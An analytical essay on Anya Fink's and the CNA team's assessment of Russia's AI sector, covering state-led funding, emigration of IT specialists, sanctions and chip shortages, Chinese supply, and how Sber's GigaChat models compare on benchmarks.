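# Anya Fink on the limits of Russia's AI sector and the effects of sanctions

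## Anya Fink's work on Russian AI and its main claims

Anya Loukianova Fink is a defence analyst who specialises in Russian strategy and nuclear weapons. In 2021 and 2022 she worked at CNA, a non-profit research organisation in Arlington, Virginia, that advises the US government. She helped to write several of its studies of artificial intelligence in Russia. The CNA team argued that Russia is unlikely to lead the field because the state and its companies direct most of the country's AI work, the chips come from abroad, and many of the people who could do the work leave. In their view, the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the sanctions that followed made each of these problems worse. But they also thought a country could be far behind in AI research and still put AI to dangerous use.

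### Chips, models and trade controls

*Training* an AI model means feeding it large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs are good enough. For a large language model, this can take weeks or months on thousands of *AI accelerators*, which are chips built for this kind of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. *Running* the trained model takes far less computing for each answer, although a service with millions of users still needs many accelerators. A device such as a drone can run a trained model on an *embedded module*, a low-power computer that fits in one hand. A country can therefore be badly short of accelerators and still have enough modules for its weapons.

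*Export controls* are legal limits on selling listed goods and technology to a country. "Sanctions" usually covers both these and financial measures such as asset freezes. Russia's official response is *import substitution*, replacing foreign products with Russian ones. Its unofficial response is *grey imports*, goods that traders bring in through third countries without the maker's consent, often in breach of export controls. In practice, import substitution relies on grey imports. According to the German Council on Foreign Relations, DGAP (2023), the state fell back on grey hardware and unlicensed software because Russian industry had not developed the key technologies.

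### Fink's career, and how much of the work is hers

Fink took her doctorate at Maryland's School of Public Policy in 2016, and then held a post at the RAND Corporation and a nuclear policy fellowship in the US Senate, according to the University of Maryland's *Experts in Residence* page. She was also a research associate at the university's centre for international security studies, CISSM, from 2009 to 2023. The European Leadership Network's *Dr Anya Loukianova Fink*, a short biography from her CNA years, lists her fields as Russian strategy and deterrence, Russian military thought and nuclear weapons. AI was never her main subject, and she came to Russian AI as a reader of military journals and doctrine. That background qualifies her to judge what the Russian armed forces want from AI, but much less to judge the software itself.

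Her later work returned towards nuclear matters. She and four co-authors wrote *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department of how AI could affect nuclear risks. By 2024 she was writing for the Congressional Research Service, which provides research to the US Congress and published her *U.S. extended deterrence and regional nuclear capabilities* (Fink, 2024). Her report for the Service on *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) lists her as an analyst in US defence policy and does not mention AI. The forecasts about Russian AI therefore date from 2021 and 2022.

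Fink is the sole author of only one of the texts behind those forecasts, *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (2021). In it, she reviewed a Russian general's article on military AI for the NATO Defense College and stated that the views were her own. She compared Russia with its rivals in one sentence, writing that in the civilian sphere, the size and scope of its AI ecosystem (the companies, ministries, universities, funders and military bodies that develop and use AI) lag behind those of the United States and China. She cited the CNA team's joint report for this, so her assessment of the sector summarizes the team's. She declined to rank the United States and Russia on military AI because they pursue different capabilities.

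Most of the argument comes from the joint report, Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2021). It appeared in May 2021 with eight authors, Fink listed third, and no signed chapters. *A Technological Divorce*, a nine-page paper by Fink and three co-authors, covers sanctions and the end of foreign cooperation. CNA (2022) published it on 5 April 2022, less than six weeks after the invasion. On 29 July, the podcast AI with AI (2022) released an interview with Fink about the effect of sanctions on Russian technology, with a link to the paper. The interview ties her to the paper more firmly than co-authorship alone would.

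The last text, CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia: A Year's Reflection* (September 2022), has no named authors. It collects the thoughts of analysts who had worked on the 2021 report, and they wrote that their intent was "not to provide a sourced document". Fink was presumably among them, but there is no way to tell which sentences are hers, and its much bleaker tone is the team's.

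### How the CNA team worked

CNA produced the 2021 report for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office then responsible for bringing AI into the US armed forces. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* project page describes CNA and the center as working closely together. For about a year, the team published a newsletter every two weeks, more than twenty issues, and used it to learn which ministries, companies, institutes and universities mattered and how they interacted. The newsletter continued after the report came out. Its issues are also unsigned, including CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2021), the issue for 8 October of that year.

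The team used only open Russian-language material: laws, official statements, product information, military journals and conference proceedings. The quality varied by subject. The team had plenty of official documents for the chapter on government but had to rely more on Russian news reports for the one on the armed forces. Edmonds and colleagues acknowledged that many of the people who speak and write about AI in Russia do not necessarily understand it. They asked specialists at CNA's centre for autonomy and AI to help with the technical meaning of some reports, but they did not attempt a technical review of Russian AI.

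Work of this kind is good at establishing which institutions exist, what the law allows and what officials intend. For example, the team could follow a law that let developers in Moscow test AI under relaxed rules from 1 July 2020, and its extension to the whole country at the end of that month. They could also notice omissions. In March 2018, a conference hosted by the Defence Ministry produced ten recommendations for advancing Russian AI, none of which mentioned private companies.

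Documents are a poor source for judging whether Russian AI works. An analyst can't learn from them how a Russian model performs against a foreign one, or how many accelerators a laboratory has. Boasting can lead analysts to overestimate Russian capability, and secrecy can lead them to underestimate it. The general whose article Fink reviewed complained of a "fashionable tendency" among his countrymen to call simple automated systems AI, and Fink herself wrote of "breathless media coverage" of individual weapons. By September 2022 the team had found no sign in open sources that Russian forces were using AI in Ukraine, but CNA admitted that AI is hard to spot because it lacks the usual visual indicators. The team's findings about money, law and people therefore deserve more confidence than its conclusions about capability.

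### The 2021 judgement

The report's overall judgement is in its opening chapter, which gives background on Russian power for readers who know AI better than they know Russia. Parts of that chapter come from an earlier CNA paper on the capacity of the Russian state, in which Edmonds and colleagues described Russia as "a relatively weak great power", weak only compared with the United States and China, and as stagnant, neither rising nor declining.

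On AI, they cautioned readers against predicting that Russia would inevitably sink into insignificance, and against fearing that it would suddenly produce an AI-enabled technology that gave it a decisive advantage over the United States. They wrote that Russia's technology base "is not positioned to produce AI-related breakthroughs" but could follow closely behind and benefit from advances made elsewhere. Although Russia did not lead in AI research, they argued that it had the potential to lead the world in turning AI into weapons, just as it had become a leader in weaponising the internet despite playing no major part in the basic research behind it.

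Several common indicators count against Russian breakthroughs in AI. Russia spent roughly 1 percent of its GDP on research and development, less than comparable countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. It had little private capital to invest because the state dominates the banks, and it had around 30,000 patent applications a year, compared with 515,180 in the United States in 2018. Other evidence counts against dismissing Russia as irrelevant. The search company Yandex, the social network VKontakte and the antivirus maker Kaspersky all held majority shares of their home markets even though Google and Facebook were free to compete, which firms in very few countries have managed. Russia also rose from 67th to 43rd in the World Economic Forum's competitiveness ranking between 2012 and 2019. The state was inefficient, but it could still force a result when the leadership cared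 enough.

For the claim that no sudden lead was coming, the team relied on a podcast interview with Sergey Levine, a Russian-born AI researcher at Berkeley. Levine argued that every major result is a small modification of earlier published work, so a breakthrough from a laboratory outside the scientific community would be very surprising. The best Russian papers were appearing in English anyway, and a secret crash programme would struggle to attract and keep the best people. This is a decent argument, and it also supports the other half of the judgement, because if progress comes from shared ideas, a country that can read the papers need not fall years behind. But that depends on laboratories continuing to publish, and on the country having enough accelerators to repeat what the papers describe. Getting enough accelerators became much harder for Russia after February 2022.

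The internet comparison is weaker. A footnote credits it to Gregory Allen, then chief of strategy and communications at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so it came from the report's client rather than from the year of research in Russian sources. It may still be right, but the two cases could differ in the respect that matters. A state can hack a foreign network or flood it with propaganda if it has skilled people and a connection to infrastructure that others have built, whereas autonomous weapons require a lot of hardware. That is a problem for the comparison, because the same chapter describes Russia as good at research and prototypes but poor at serial production. Typically, one organisation fails to deliver an essential component and delays everyone else.

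Still, most AI weapons only have to run a model, which someone else may have trained. The comparison could well hold for propaganda or a drone with an embedded module, but fail for a large language model that Russian engineers train from scratch.

Sixteen months later, CNA called the outlook "bleak". It repeated that Russia had little prospect of matching the United States or China in the medium term, and added that any timetable for doing so had slipped badly. More importantly, its analysts now thought it had become harder for Russia even to take advantage of new developments, which weakens the "follow closely" part of the 2021 judgement. They did not repeat the internet comparison.

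### Competing views

Russian officials and Sber, the state-controlled bank that builds the GigaChat language models, believe that talent and domestic models can make up for scarce hardware. The Kremlin says sanctions "will not have a critical impact" on a market already moving to Russian alternatives, a claim that Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian IT Sector Effectively Serves the Kremlin Despite Sanctions* treats as propaganda.

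A different argument is that sanctions help Russia in a way, by pushing it towards self-reliance. Tech in Africa gives an optimistic version with little evidence, claiming that the pressure has nudged Russia into building the independent technological base it used to lack. DFRLab's *Russia's digital tech isolationism* (2024) supports the idea somewhat better. It found that many people in the Russian government and technology sector want isolation, though this doesn't show that Russia can manage it. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* (2026) contends that even the most technically sophisticated private institutions in Russia now build their AI on Chinese foundations, which would mean that Russia has changed suppliers and is no more independent than before.

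Another view is that Russian AI should be judged by its use on the battlefield and that research rankings are irrelevant. In an interview with Samuel Bendett, one of Fink's co-authors on the 2021 report, the Modern War Institute at West Point treated how Russian military leaders want to use AI in combat as the most fundamental question. This view hardly conflicts with the CNA judgement, since it covers only the part about weapons.

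## State companies, government money and the shortage of specialists

Edmonds and colleagues at CNA have doubts about Russian AI partly because they found that state-owned firms do the vast majority of the country's AI research and development. The government pays for most of this work and is also a major customer, because much of the demand comes from public safety, transport and healthcare.

### Sber, Skolkovo and Yandex

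At the government's request, Sber drafted an AI roadmap, which estimated what each technology would cost to develop, and then the national strategy, which sets the direction of state AI programmes until 2030. Both appeared in October 2019. Sber also prepared the AI federal project of August 2020, which attached budgets and targets to the strategy. It stood to earn a great deal from carrying out all three plans. Edmonds and colleagues think Sber got the job partly because its chief executive, German Gref, is a longtime ally of Putin, and partly because Gref had turned a feeble Soviet-era bureaucracy into a firm that Russians cite as a model of efficiency. Even so, in December 2020 Putin told Gref to remember that Sber is first of all a bank.

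Most of the research money goes through the Skolkovo Foundation, which then-president Dmitry Medvedev launched in 2010 as a Russian answer to Silicon Valley. The foundation gives grants, houses startups, runs competitions and introduces young firms to investors, and private money now passes through it too. According to *The Kremlin*, a 2026 article from the Indian foreign-policy institute Gateway House, Skolkovo exempts promising companies from tax entirely and offers grants of up to $5 million alongside co-investment.

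In the CNA report, Edmonds and colleagues called Yandex "somewhat sidelined", even though it was Russia's largest technology company, because the Kremlin distrusted a privately owned firm. Putin had suggested that Americans had a hand in founding it, and in 2019 Yandex accepted a restructuring that gave a Kremlin-linked group a veto over major decisions. So, at least for the period of the report, it is wrong to pair Sber and Yandex as the two leaders of Russian AI, as people often do. Putin did so in the autumn of 2024, in remarks quoted in *Russia at the Forefront of Front-Line AI* (Buksha, 2025).

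But Yandex also took part in the work on the strategy and the roadmap, and it belonged to an industry alliance whose advice the government took, along with Sber, the internet company Mail.ru, the oil company Gazprom Neft and others. It had its own voice assistant and self-driving car project. It lacked Sber's influence over policy and public money, but that is weak evidence of which company had the better engineers.

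### Why state money might slow innovation

A company that depends on grants can do well by becoming good at winning them instead of making something customers want, which economists call rent-seeking. Edmonds and colleagues took this worry from an analyst at the Gaidar Institute, a Russian centre for economic research, who wrote that direct subsidies "will not motivate market participants to boost their efficiency". They expected ministries to behave similarly, overstating their progress on AI to get more money.

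Large firms are also better placed to get state support. In surveys that the report cites, 72 percent of large Russian companies used some form of it, compared with 45 percent of medium-sized and 42 percent of small ones, and 39 percent of startups were disappointed with what the state offered. These figures don't include how much each company received, so they can't show how unevenly the money was distributed. But they are consistent with smaller firms' complaint that government money gives state-owned and large companies an advantage in the market.

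State firms face little competitive pressure to spend government money well. They are also exposed to politics. In June 2020 the authorities arrested the head of the state-backed Russian Venture Company on fraud charges, and Edmonds and colleagues thought such risks could put innovators off the field.

Few private investors were available to back the small companies that the state neglected. The market research firm IDC put private investment in Russian AI at $172.5 million in 2019. Public money was replacing shrinking foreign venture capital, so founders went back to the same ministries and state companies.

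The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), a leading AI university, estimated that Russia had about 2 percent of the world's AI startups, roughly in line with its share of the world economy, but only 0.3 percent of the investment. On those figures, the average Russian startup received about one-seventh of the world average. The 2 percent was only an order-of-magnitude figure. If the true share was 1 percent, the average Russian startup received nearly a third of the world average, and if it was 4 percent, less than a thirteenth. A few enormous American and Chinese deals also raise the world average, so a typical Russian startup was probably less far behind a typical foreign one than the ratio implies.

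It is harder to say how much of the lag comes from state control. The Chinese state also directs AI, and Edmonds and colleagues counted China's public-private collaboration as a success. They therefore object mainly to Moscow's choice of who does the work. Beijing sets goals and lets private companies pursue them, whereas Moscow gave the work to companies it already owned. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on general economics and Russian complaints. They did not compare similar AI projects in state and private firms.

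The state also put up little of the money for AI. Sber's roadmap called for 392 billion rubles by 2024, of which only 57 billion would come from the budget. By December 2020 the deputy prime minister in charge was promising 86.5 billion for the AI federal project, with 24.6 billion from the federal budget and 55 billion from Sber. Officials also struggled to spend the money they had, a problem that a bigger budget won't solve. The Digital Economy programme, the national project that covers AI, used 53.6 percent of its budget in 2019, the lowest share of any national project, and 20.6 percent of the year's allocation in the first nine months of 2020.

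However, Edmonds and colleagues also judged that AI companies were better shielded from corruption than most Russian businesses. The field was small, with few rich companies to prey on, and firms that work online need fewer of the licences and premises that give officials leverage. The leadership also wanted the technology badly enough to restrain its own bureaucrats. Startup growth had picked up considerably, which Edmonds and colleagues attributed directly to a more coherent state policy, with grants of up to 20 million rubles and competitions that put developers in touch with buyers. They called the private AI sector "surprisingly vigorous" for its size. State money may have helped these companies start but later kept them from growing large.

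### The shortage before the war

The shortage of specialists limits what money can achieve. In early 2021 a Russian deputy minister said the country lacked between 500,000 and 1 million IT workers, including both generalists and highly skilled specialists. By the government's count, the IT industry employed only about 680,000 people that year, so the claimed shortage was roughly as large as the industry. The estimate probably reflects how far officials hoped to digitise the economy more than how many jobs companies were trying to fill.

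In May 2019 Gref said that Russia had 6,000 to 6,500 people working as AI developers, which he said was fewer than a single Microsoft laboratory had. MIPT counted about 18,300 graduates that year in subjects related to AI, some 2,000 of them from the top AI universities. The AI federal project started from a baseline of 650 AI specialists a year and aimed for 4,241 by 2024. These counts differ so much that they must be based on different definitions of an AI specialist.

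Many of the best graduates had good reason to leave Russia. Edmonds and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate that Russian developers earned around a quarter of what American developers did, and they thought pay was probably the main cause of the brain drain. Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*, however, cites earlier work showing that Russia's pre-war exchange of academic researchers with other countries had become fairly balanced, with arrivals roughly making up for departures.

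### How many left after the invasion

The first estimates of how many IT specialists had left Russia differed by a factor of three or more. On 22 March 2022 the Russian Association for Electronic Communications, an internet industry body, told members of parliament that 50,000 to 70,000 had already gone and that another 100,000 could follow in April, as The Moscow Times (2022) reported. Russoft, an association of software companies, first counted 7,000 to 8,000 departures, then raised its figure to 18,000 to 20,000 for February and March. Russoft was open about its method, which was to count departures among its member companies' employees and use a survey of 700 programmers to account for freelancers. The larger estimate came from a lobby addressing lawmakers about the industry's future, which gave it an incentive to raise alarm.

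The most commonly repeated figure comes from the government. In December 2022 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists had left that year and stayed abroad, up to 10 percent of the workforce, and that 80 percent of them still worked for Russian companies. Interfax's *About 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022* (2022) reported his statement. DFRLab later wrote that around 100,000 technologists "at least" had fled, but it cites the same statement, so it is not separate evidence.

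The best independent check comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, Wachs (2022) took 15,543 highly active developers whose profiles placed them in Russia in February 2021 and checked their profiles again in June and November 2022. By November, 11.1 percent listed a new country, up from 7.4 percent in June, before Russia began drafting reservists. The share was 2.8 percent in ten comparable countries in the region. The difference, about 8 percent of the Russian developers, is close to the minister's figure.

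Another 13.2 percent had removed or obscured their location, and 3.5 percent had deleted their accounts. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Code running out* (2023) concluded from open data of this kind that one in four developers may have left. That is possible, but Russian programmers in 2022 had good reasons to hide their location even if they stayed in the country. If everyone who hid their location or deleted their account had also emigrated, the excess over the comparison countries would be 20 percent. The loss among these developers is therefore probably between 8 and 20 percent.

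The most worrying result for Russia is Wachs's finding that the developers who left had written significantly more code than those who stayed and had been more central to the network of people working together. A country can replace an average programmer fairly quickly, but the few thousand people who can train a large model are harder to replace, and none of these estimates counts them separately. If AI developers left at the same rates, between 500 and 1,200 of Gref's 6,000 would have gone, far too few to show up in national statistics.

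### Measures to keep them, and the official case

The government reacted within weeks. A decree that Putin signed in March 2022 freed IT companies from income tax and inspections for three years and gave them cheaper loans. Their employees got low-interest mortgages and an exemption from conscription while they kept their jobs, CNA's newsletter reported that month. The exemption gave young men a reason to stay with their employers as well as in the country. By September, according to CNA, the government and the industry were considering a return to the Soviet rule that made state-funded graduates work for assigned organisations for three years.

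CNA wrote that the tax breaks and mortgages "have not yielded results" and were unlikely to. Russian officials can reasonably point to the industry's workforce, which grew by 12 percent in 2022, to 761,000, and to its pay, which rose by 19 percent to twice the level of other industries, according to Russoft's *Number of Russia’s IT industry employees rises by 12% in 2022* (2023), citing a deputy minister. The industry therefore added about 80,000 people in the year that 100,000 left the country. Some of the emigrants may still be on Russian payrolls and so counted in the total, but most of the growth must have come from somewhere else. Western companies' departure probably helped. Natalya Kasperskaya, head of the security firm InfoWatch, predicted in March 2022 that it would ease the shortage, according to ICT.Moscow's *Ministry of Digital Development to Support IT Developers* (2022).

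Many of those who remained were also hopeful. Researchers at HSE University in Moscow surveyed 5,156 people connected with IT between October and December 2022. The university's *Majority of Russian IT Specialists Do Not Plan to Relocate* reports that 40.6 percent expected a technological breakthrough now that foreign competitors had gone, and that most had no plans to move. However, many of the people most eager to leave had already left by then.

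In April 2024 the ministry said that two-thirds of the tech workers who had fled were back and that it had seen no outflow for a year. It was apparently responding to a news report that Russian tech workers' demand for European residence permits had more than tripled that quarter, according to The Moscow Times' *Two-Thirds of Tech Workers Who Fled Country Have Returned, Russia Says* (2024). The reliability of the two-thirds figure depends on how the ministry counted returns. In May 2022 it had used mobile operators' data on the SIM cards of people who left and came back, according to Interfax's *IT sector's backbone staff remains in Russia* (2022). A SIM card that reappears in Russia could belong to someone who has moved back or to someone who is only visiting.

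The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine disagrees about returns. Its *russia's IT Industry Loses Personnel and Control* (2025) gives more than 20,000 departures over three years and only about 300 returns a year. Ukraine is a party to the war and has every reason to exaggerate the damage, so it is odd that its total for departures is a fifth of the Russian minister's 100,000. If two-thirds of the minister's total did come back, about 33,000 are still away. Both governments' figures therefore imply a lasting loss in the low tens of thousands, a few percent of the workforce.

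The official case seems stronger than CNA's account of an "intellectual exodus" on the number of specialists, at least for the IT industry as a whole. It is much weaker on their quality, because the GitHub evidence suggests the opposite and the ministry's totals don't measure quality. Russia also seems to be slowly losing scientists. Ding cites a recent estimate that it has a net loss of about 0.8 percent of its active researchers every year, across nearly all fields.

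### Has the sector become more dependent on the state?

In September 2022 CNA forecast that Russian AI companies would become "more wholly reliant on the Russian government and large corporations". The forecast has held up well so far. In 2025 a state-owned agricultural bank bought half of Avito, the country's largest classified-advertising site. The state-owned Russian Direct Investment Fund, which used to invest alongside Japanese and Gulf partners, now invests alone. In July 2026 the lower house of parliament passed an AI law that gives models labelled "trusted" preference in state purchasing and leaves the rest with little or no state money. All three examples come from a Gateway House article that is broadly favourable to the Russian model.

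The forecast was fairly safe, though. In 2021 Edmonds and colleagues already expected the state's role in digital technology to grow, and some of the largest changes came before CNA made its prediction. Companies linked to Gazprom, the state gas company, took control of VK, which owns the social network VKontakte, in December 2021, before the invasion. The war probably sped up a trend that was already under way.

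Planned federal spending on AI has fallen even as dependence on the state has grown. Buksha reports that it fell from 56.8 billion rubles in the 2019 plan, which covered the period to 2024, to 24.6 billion in the 2023 plan, which covers the period to 2030. Money from outside the budget fell from 160 billion to 14 billion. She attributes this to sanctions and emigration, but the deputy prime minister had already announced a federal contribution of exactly 24.6 billion in December 2020, so much of the cut in federal money seems to have come before the war. The fall in outside money is more telling because it suggests that companies became less willing or less able to pay for AI projects.

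Gateway House's strongest evidence for the state-led approach comes from medicine. A state platform launched in 2024 offers 17 AI services that help radiologists read scans, and operates in 74 regions and 2,000 hospitals. The government is the regulator, the funder and the owner of the hospitals, so it can put a useful product into service quickly. Competing for customers who have a choice is harder. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, describes Sber's GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. VK has had state support and hardly any competition, yet its shares have lost more than 80 percent of their value in five years. The war and sanctions account for part of that fall, but protection clearly wasn't enough to make the company thrive.

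In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to Russian investors and kept a few foreign units, which became Nebius, a company that rents out computing power for AI. Arkady Volozh, one of Yandex's founders, runs it from the Netherlands. In 2025 Nebius signed a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft. Kiselev argues that no company inside Russia could have won that contract, even without sanctions, because no global corporation wants Russian state agencies to have access to its data.

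## Imported chips and what sanctions changed

Nebius can order Nvidia's accelerators like any other cloud company, while firms in Russia have had to get them through middlemen since 2022. Russia depended on foreign chips long before that. In 2021 Edmonds and colleagues wrote that Russian AI ran on American, Taiwanese and South Korean semiconductors because the domestic electronics industry was small and worked mostly on military orders. Russia ranked low in supercomputing power, and its scientists were lobbying for a national plan to build more. Sber had used Nvidia accelerators to build its Christofari supercomputer, one of the country's main machines for AI.

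The 2021 report's chapter on the AI ecosystem covers the lack of computing hardware in a single paragraph. The weakness seemed manageable at the time, and the brief treatment was reasonable enough while any Russian company with the money could buy the chips it needed.

### What Russia lost in the spring of 2022

Two weeks before Fink and her co-authors published *A Technological Divorce*, CNA's newsletter of 21 March 2022 had already listed many of the losses.

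The American export controls of February 2022 covered many chips that foreign factories made with American tools or software, and Taiwan added restrictions of its own. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other firms' designs, therefore stopped supplying Russia and stopped making the Elbrus and Baikal processors, which Russian engineers had designed but no Russian factory could produce to the same standard. According to the newsletter, most Russian makers of chips and servers would be unable to operate for the foreseeable future. Moving the designs to another factory was difficult because each manufacturer has its own design rules. The Carnegie Endowment says that adapting a TSMC design for a different manufacturer is only marginally easier than starting again.

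Other losses were partly voluntary. Intel and AMD stopped shipping processors, including graphics processors, to Russia, and Oracle, SAP, Cisco, Apple, Dell and Microsoft stopped or suspended business there. CNA attributed these exits to sanctions or to the reputational and moral consequences of staying. DFRLab later added fear for employees' safety, support for Ukraine and Russian government restrictions as reasons, and noted that companies often had several at once. The exits therefore can't be divided neatly into forced and voluntary ones.

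A company that left Russia to protect its reputation can return without any change in the law. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, predicted that foreign firms would be "more than eager" to reclaim their positions. But export controls forbid the sale of advanced accelerators to Russia, so firms' eagerness to return matters little for those chips.

Russia also lost research partners. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ended its work with Skoltech, the university at Skolkovo, the day after the invasion began. The partnership dated from 2011, and in 2019 the two universities had extended it for another five years. They had nine joint projects under way. In 2021 Edmonds and colleagues had singled out Samsung and Huawei as the channels for Russia's most substantial foreign agreements on AI. Within eighteen months, Samsung, which had a strong presence in Russian AI research, had withdrawn,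 and Huawei had withdrawn partially and sharply reduced its research cooperation. China had not joined the sanctions, but Huawei feared *secondary sanctions*, the penalties that the United States can impose on foreign companies for dealing with Russia.

The CNA team expected long-term harm mainly because sanctions also covered the technology Russia would need to build modern factories and replace foreign chips. That technology came from the countries that had just cut Russia off. Bendett wrote in Defense One (2022) that company exits, emigration and sanctions together "may hobble domestic AI research and development for years to come", but that the research would not stop.

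### From limited prospects to a bleak outlook

The team's judgement changed mostly in timing and confidence between May 2021 and September 2022, when it saw Russia's already distant goals as "greatly delayed". Hardware had been one problem among several in the 2021 report, but in CNA's September 2022 paper it came up in the sections on government, private companies and foreign cooperation. The analysts thought the state would struggle even to replace and upgrade ordinary office computers, let alone introduce AI.

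They saw some grounds for optimism. Russian companies had lived with import-substitution rules since 2014, so in their view the sanctions mostly sped up work that firms already knew they had to do. They expected companies to retool and bring production home, with "strong supplementation from the Chinese market". That last expectation is hard to reconcile with their own account of Huawei's withdrawal. If one of China's largest technology companies was afraid to do business in Russia, it was unclear which other Chinese companies would supply Russian firms.

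### Did the chips run out?

In March 2022 a Russian association of electronics manufacturers estimated that the country had enough processors for one to two years and enough hard disks and computer memory for three or four months.

Russian AI development continued after that. Sber presented GigaChat MAX in November 2024 and later trained GigaChat 3 Ultra, which has about 702 billion *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Training a model of that size takes a large cluster of accelerators. The association had estimated how long existing stocks would last, and Russia kept importing chips.

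Russia's imports of graphics processors and other chips essential for AI were 84 percent lower in 2024 than before the war, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis of United Nations trade data in To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. The true fall was probably smaller, because trade statistics can miss grey imports. But laboratories elsewhere were buying far more AI chips than before the war, so Russia would have lost ground even if its imports had stayed level.

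Grey imports are also expensive. An advanced accelerator costs $30,000 to $40,000 on the open market, and The Bell's *How Russia is losing the AI race* reports that extra logistics raise the price further in Russia. Developers there cannot easily rent computing power instead, because Western providers have left.

But price is unlikely to be the main obstacle for Sber. In January 2026 it paid 27 billion rubles, roughly $330 million, for a stake in a chipmaker. At open-market prices, the same money would buy between 8,000 and 11,000 accelerators. Finding a seller is harder. Podorozhnyy, who keeps in touch with AI experts in Russia, told the Journal that "the crucial problem is buying them at scale". A middleman can bring in a few dozen accelerators without attracting much attention, but a cluster for training a leading model needs many thousands, preferably identical and delivered together.

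### Russian-made AI chips

The CNA newsletter that reported TSMC's departure also reported that a Russian company, NTC Module, was developing three AI chips with a state grant of more than 7 billion rubles. Neuro-B was for devices such as drones and smart cameras, Neuro-C for servers and training neural networks, and Neuro-M for cheap wearable gadgets. Engineering samples were due in 2024, 2025 and 2026. CNA called the project "a significant advance in Russian chip development".

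That was too generous, because the chips were to be of the 5-nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean newer manufacturing methods, which fit more circuitry onto a chip). In March 2022 only TSMC and Samsung could make such chips in volume, and both were based in places that had joined the sanctions, so NTC Module could finish its designs and have nowhere to manufacture them. According to To Vima, Russian chipmakers now aim to produce 28-nanometre chips at home by 2030, which TSMC began making in 2011. If Neuro-C had reached mass production on schedule, Sber would have had a domestic alternative to Nvidia by 2026, but it was looking for accelerators in China instead.

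Sber is also developing a processor that does some of its arithmetic with light, which could reduce the energy needed to run models. It showed a prototype on 28 November 2026. According to Kommersant's *«Сбер» разработал собственный чип для ИИ-вычислений* (2026), the prototype performs more than a trillion operations a second. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, performs about a thousand times as many. The prototype is far from replacing an imported accelerator, although prototypes often improve quickly. Edmonds and colleagues had already observed that Russia is better at prototypes than at mass production.

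Element, the chipmaker in which Sber bought a stake, may matter more. Sber raised its holding to 49.8 percent in the summer of 2026, and the government wants the Sber subsidiary that holds the shares to consolidate the country's chip production. This addresses the right problem, but it will not provide accelerators for the models Sber wants to train in the next few years.

### Has China replaced the West?

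In 2022, CNA's analysts expected China to supply Russia with chips. For electronics in general, it largely has. China is now Russia's main supplier of imported electronics in sensitive sectors, as Bryanski (2026) reported for Reuters in *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model*. But the supply of accelerators was still uncertain more than four years after the invasion. In May 2026, during a visit by Putin to China, Gref, the head of Russia's best-funded AI company, told Russian state television that he was "hoping" to use Chinese chips for GigaChat.

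Gref did not say which chips he wanted. The most likely candidate is Huawei's Ascend 950, the most advanced Chinese accelerator, which still trails Nvidia's H200. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are rushing to order it. China is itself short of accelerators, and Huawei has little reason to put a Russian bank ahead of its largest domestic customers. Selling to the bank would also carry the risk of secondary sanctions.

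Chinese hardware has made more progress at Moscow State University, where Putin's daughter Katerina Tikhonova heads an AI institute. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips* describes a closed AI infrastructure there that is sovereign "only on paper and in officials' speeches". In April 2026 Tikhonova told a conference that "talent is everything" in building AI. Ostrovsky (2026), in *Russia Wants AI Sovereignty. It Has a Chip Problem*, in effect disagreed, arguing that new faculties and curricula draw on Russia's traditional strength in mathematics but do little to address the hardware shortage, which he considers the country's greatest weakness in AI.

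CNA's forecast about China was about half right. China supplies Russia with a great deal, but by mid-2026 it had not ended the shortage that limits large models.

### How far Russian models trail

GigaChat MAX scored 80 percent on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, in November 2024. American models had done that more than a year earlier, as Dubow (2025) pointed out in The Moscow Times. Russian models did not do especially well in Russian either. In December 2025 the best of them ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, where users rate models' answers. It came behind older versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to the Journal's article, which the blog climateerinvest (2025) reposted.

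In September 2026 Sber released GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning, a version that works through a problem before answering. Dexter (2026), in *Российский ответ на DeepSeek R1 и OpenAI o4-mini*, presented it as Russia's answer to DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI o4-mini, which came out in January and April 2025.

GigaChat 4, which Sber released on 26 November 2026, is much stronger. It can work on its own for several hours and complete more than a hundred steps, according to ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026). Faisal's *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (2026) reports that it scored 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached the same score a year earlier, so Sber is about a year behind the American leaders on that test.

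The gap is wider on harder work. On DeepSWE, a test of longer programming tasks, GigaChat 4 scored 35.4 percent and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 74.3 percent. Most good models get similar scores on a test they have nearly mastered, so DeepSWE probably measures the gap better. Sber also left the strongest open Chinese models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, out of its comparison.

### What Sber takes from China

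Sber says in ai-sage's *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (702B-A36B)*, the model's description on Sber's developer page, that it trained GigaChat 3 Ultra from scratch on its own data and that DeepSeek V3 "inspired" the design. The most important borrowed idea is the *mixture of experts*, in which a model consists of many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each word or part of a word. GigaChat 3 Ultra uses about 36 billion of its 702 billion parameters at a time, so each step takes about a twentieth of the arithmetic that a conventional model of the same size would need.

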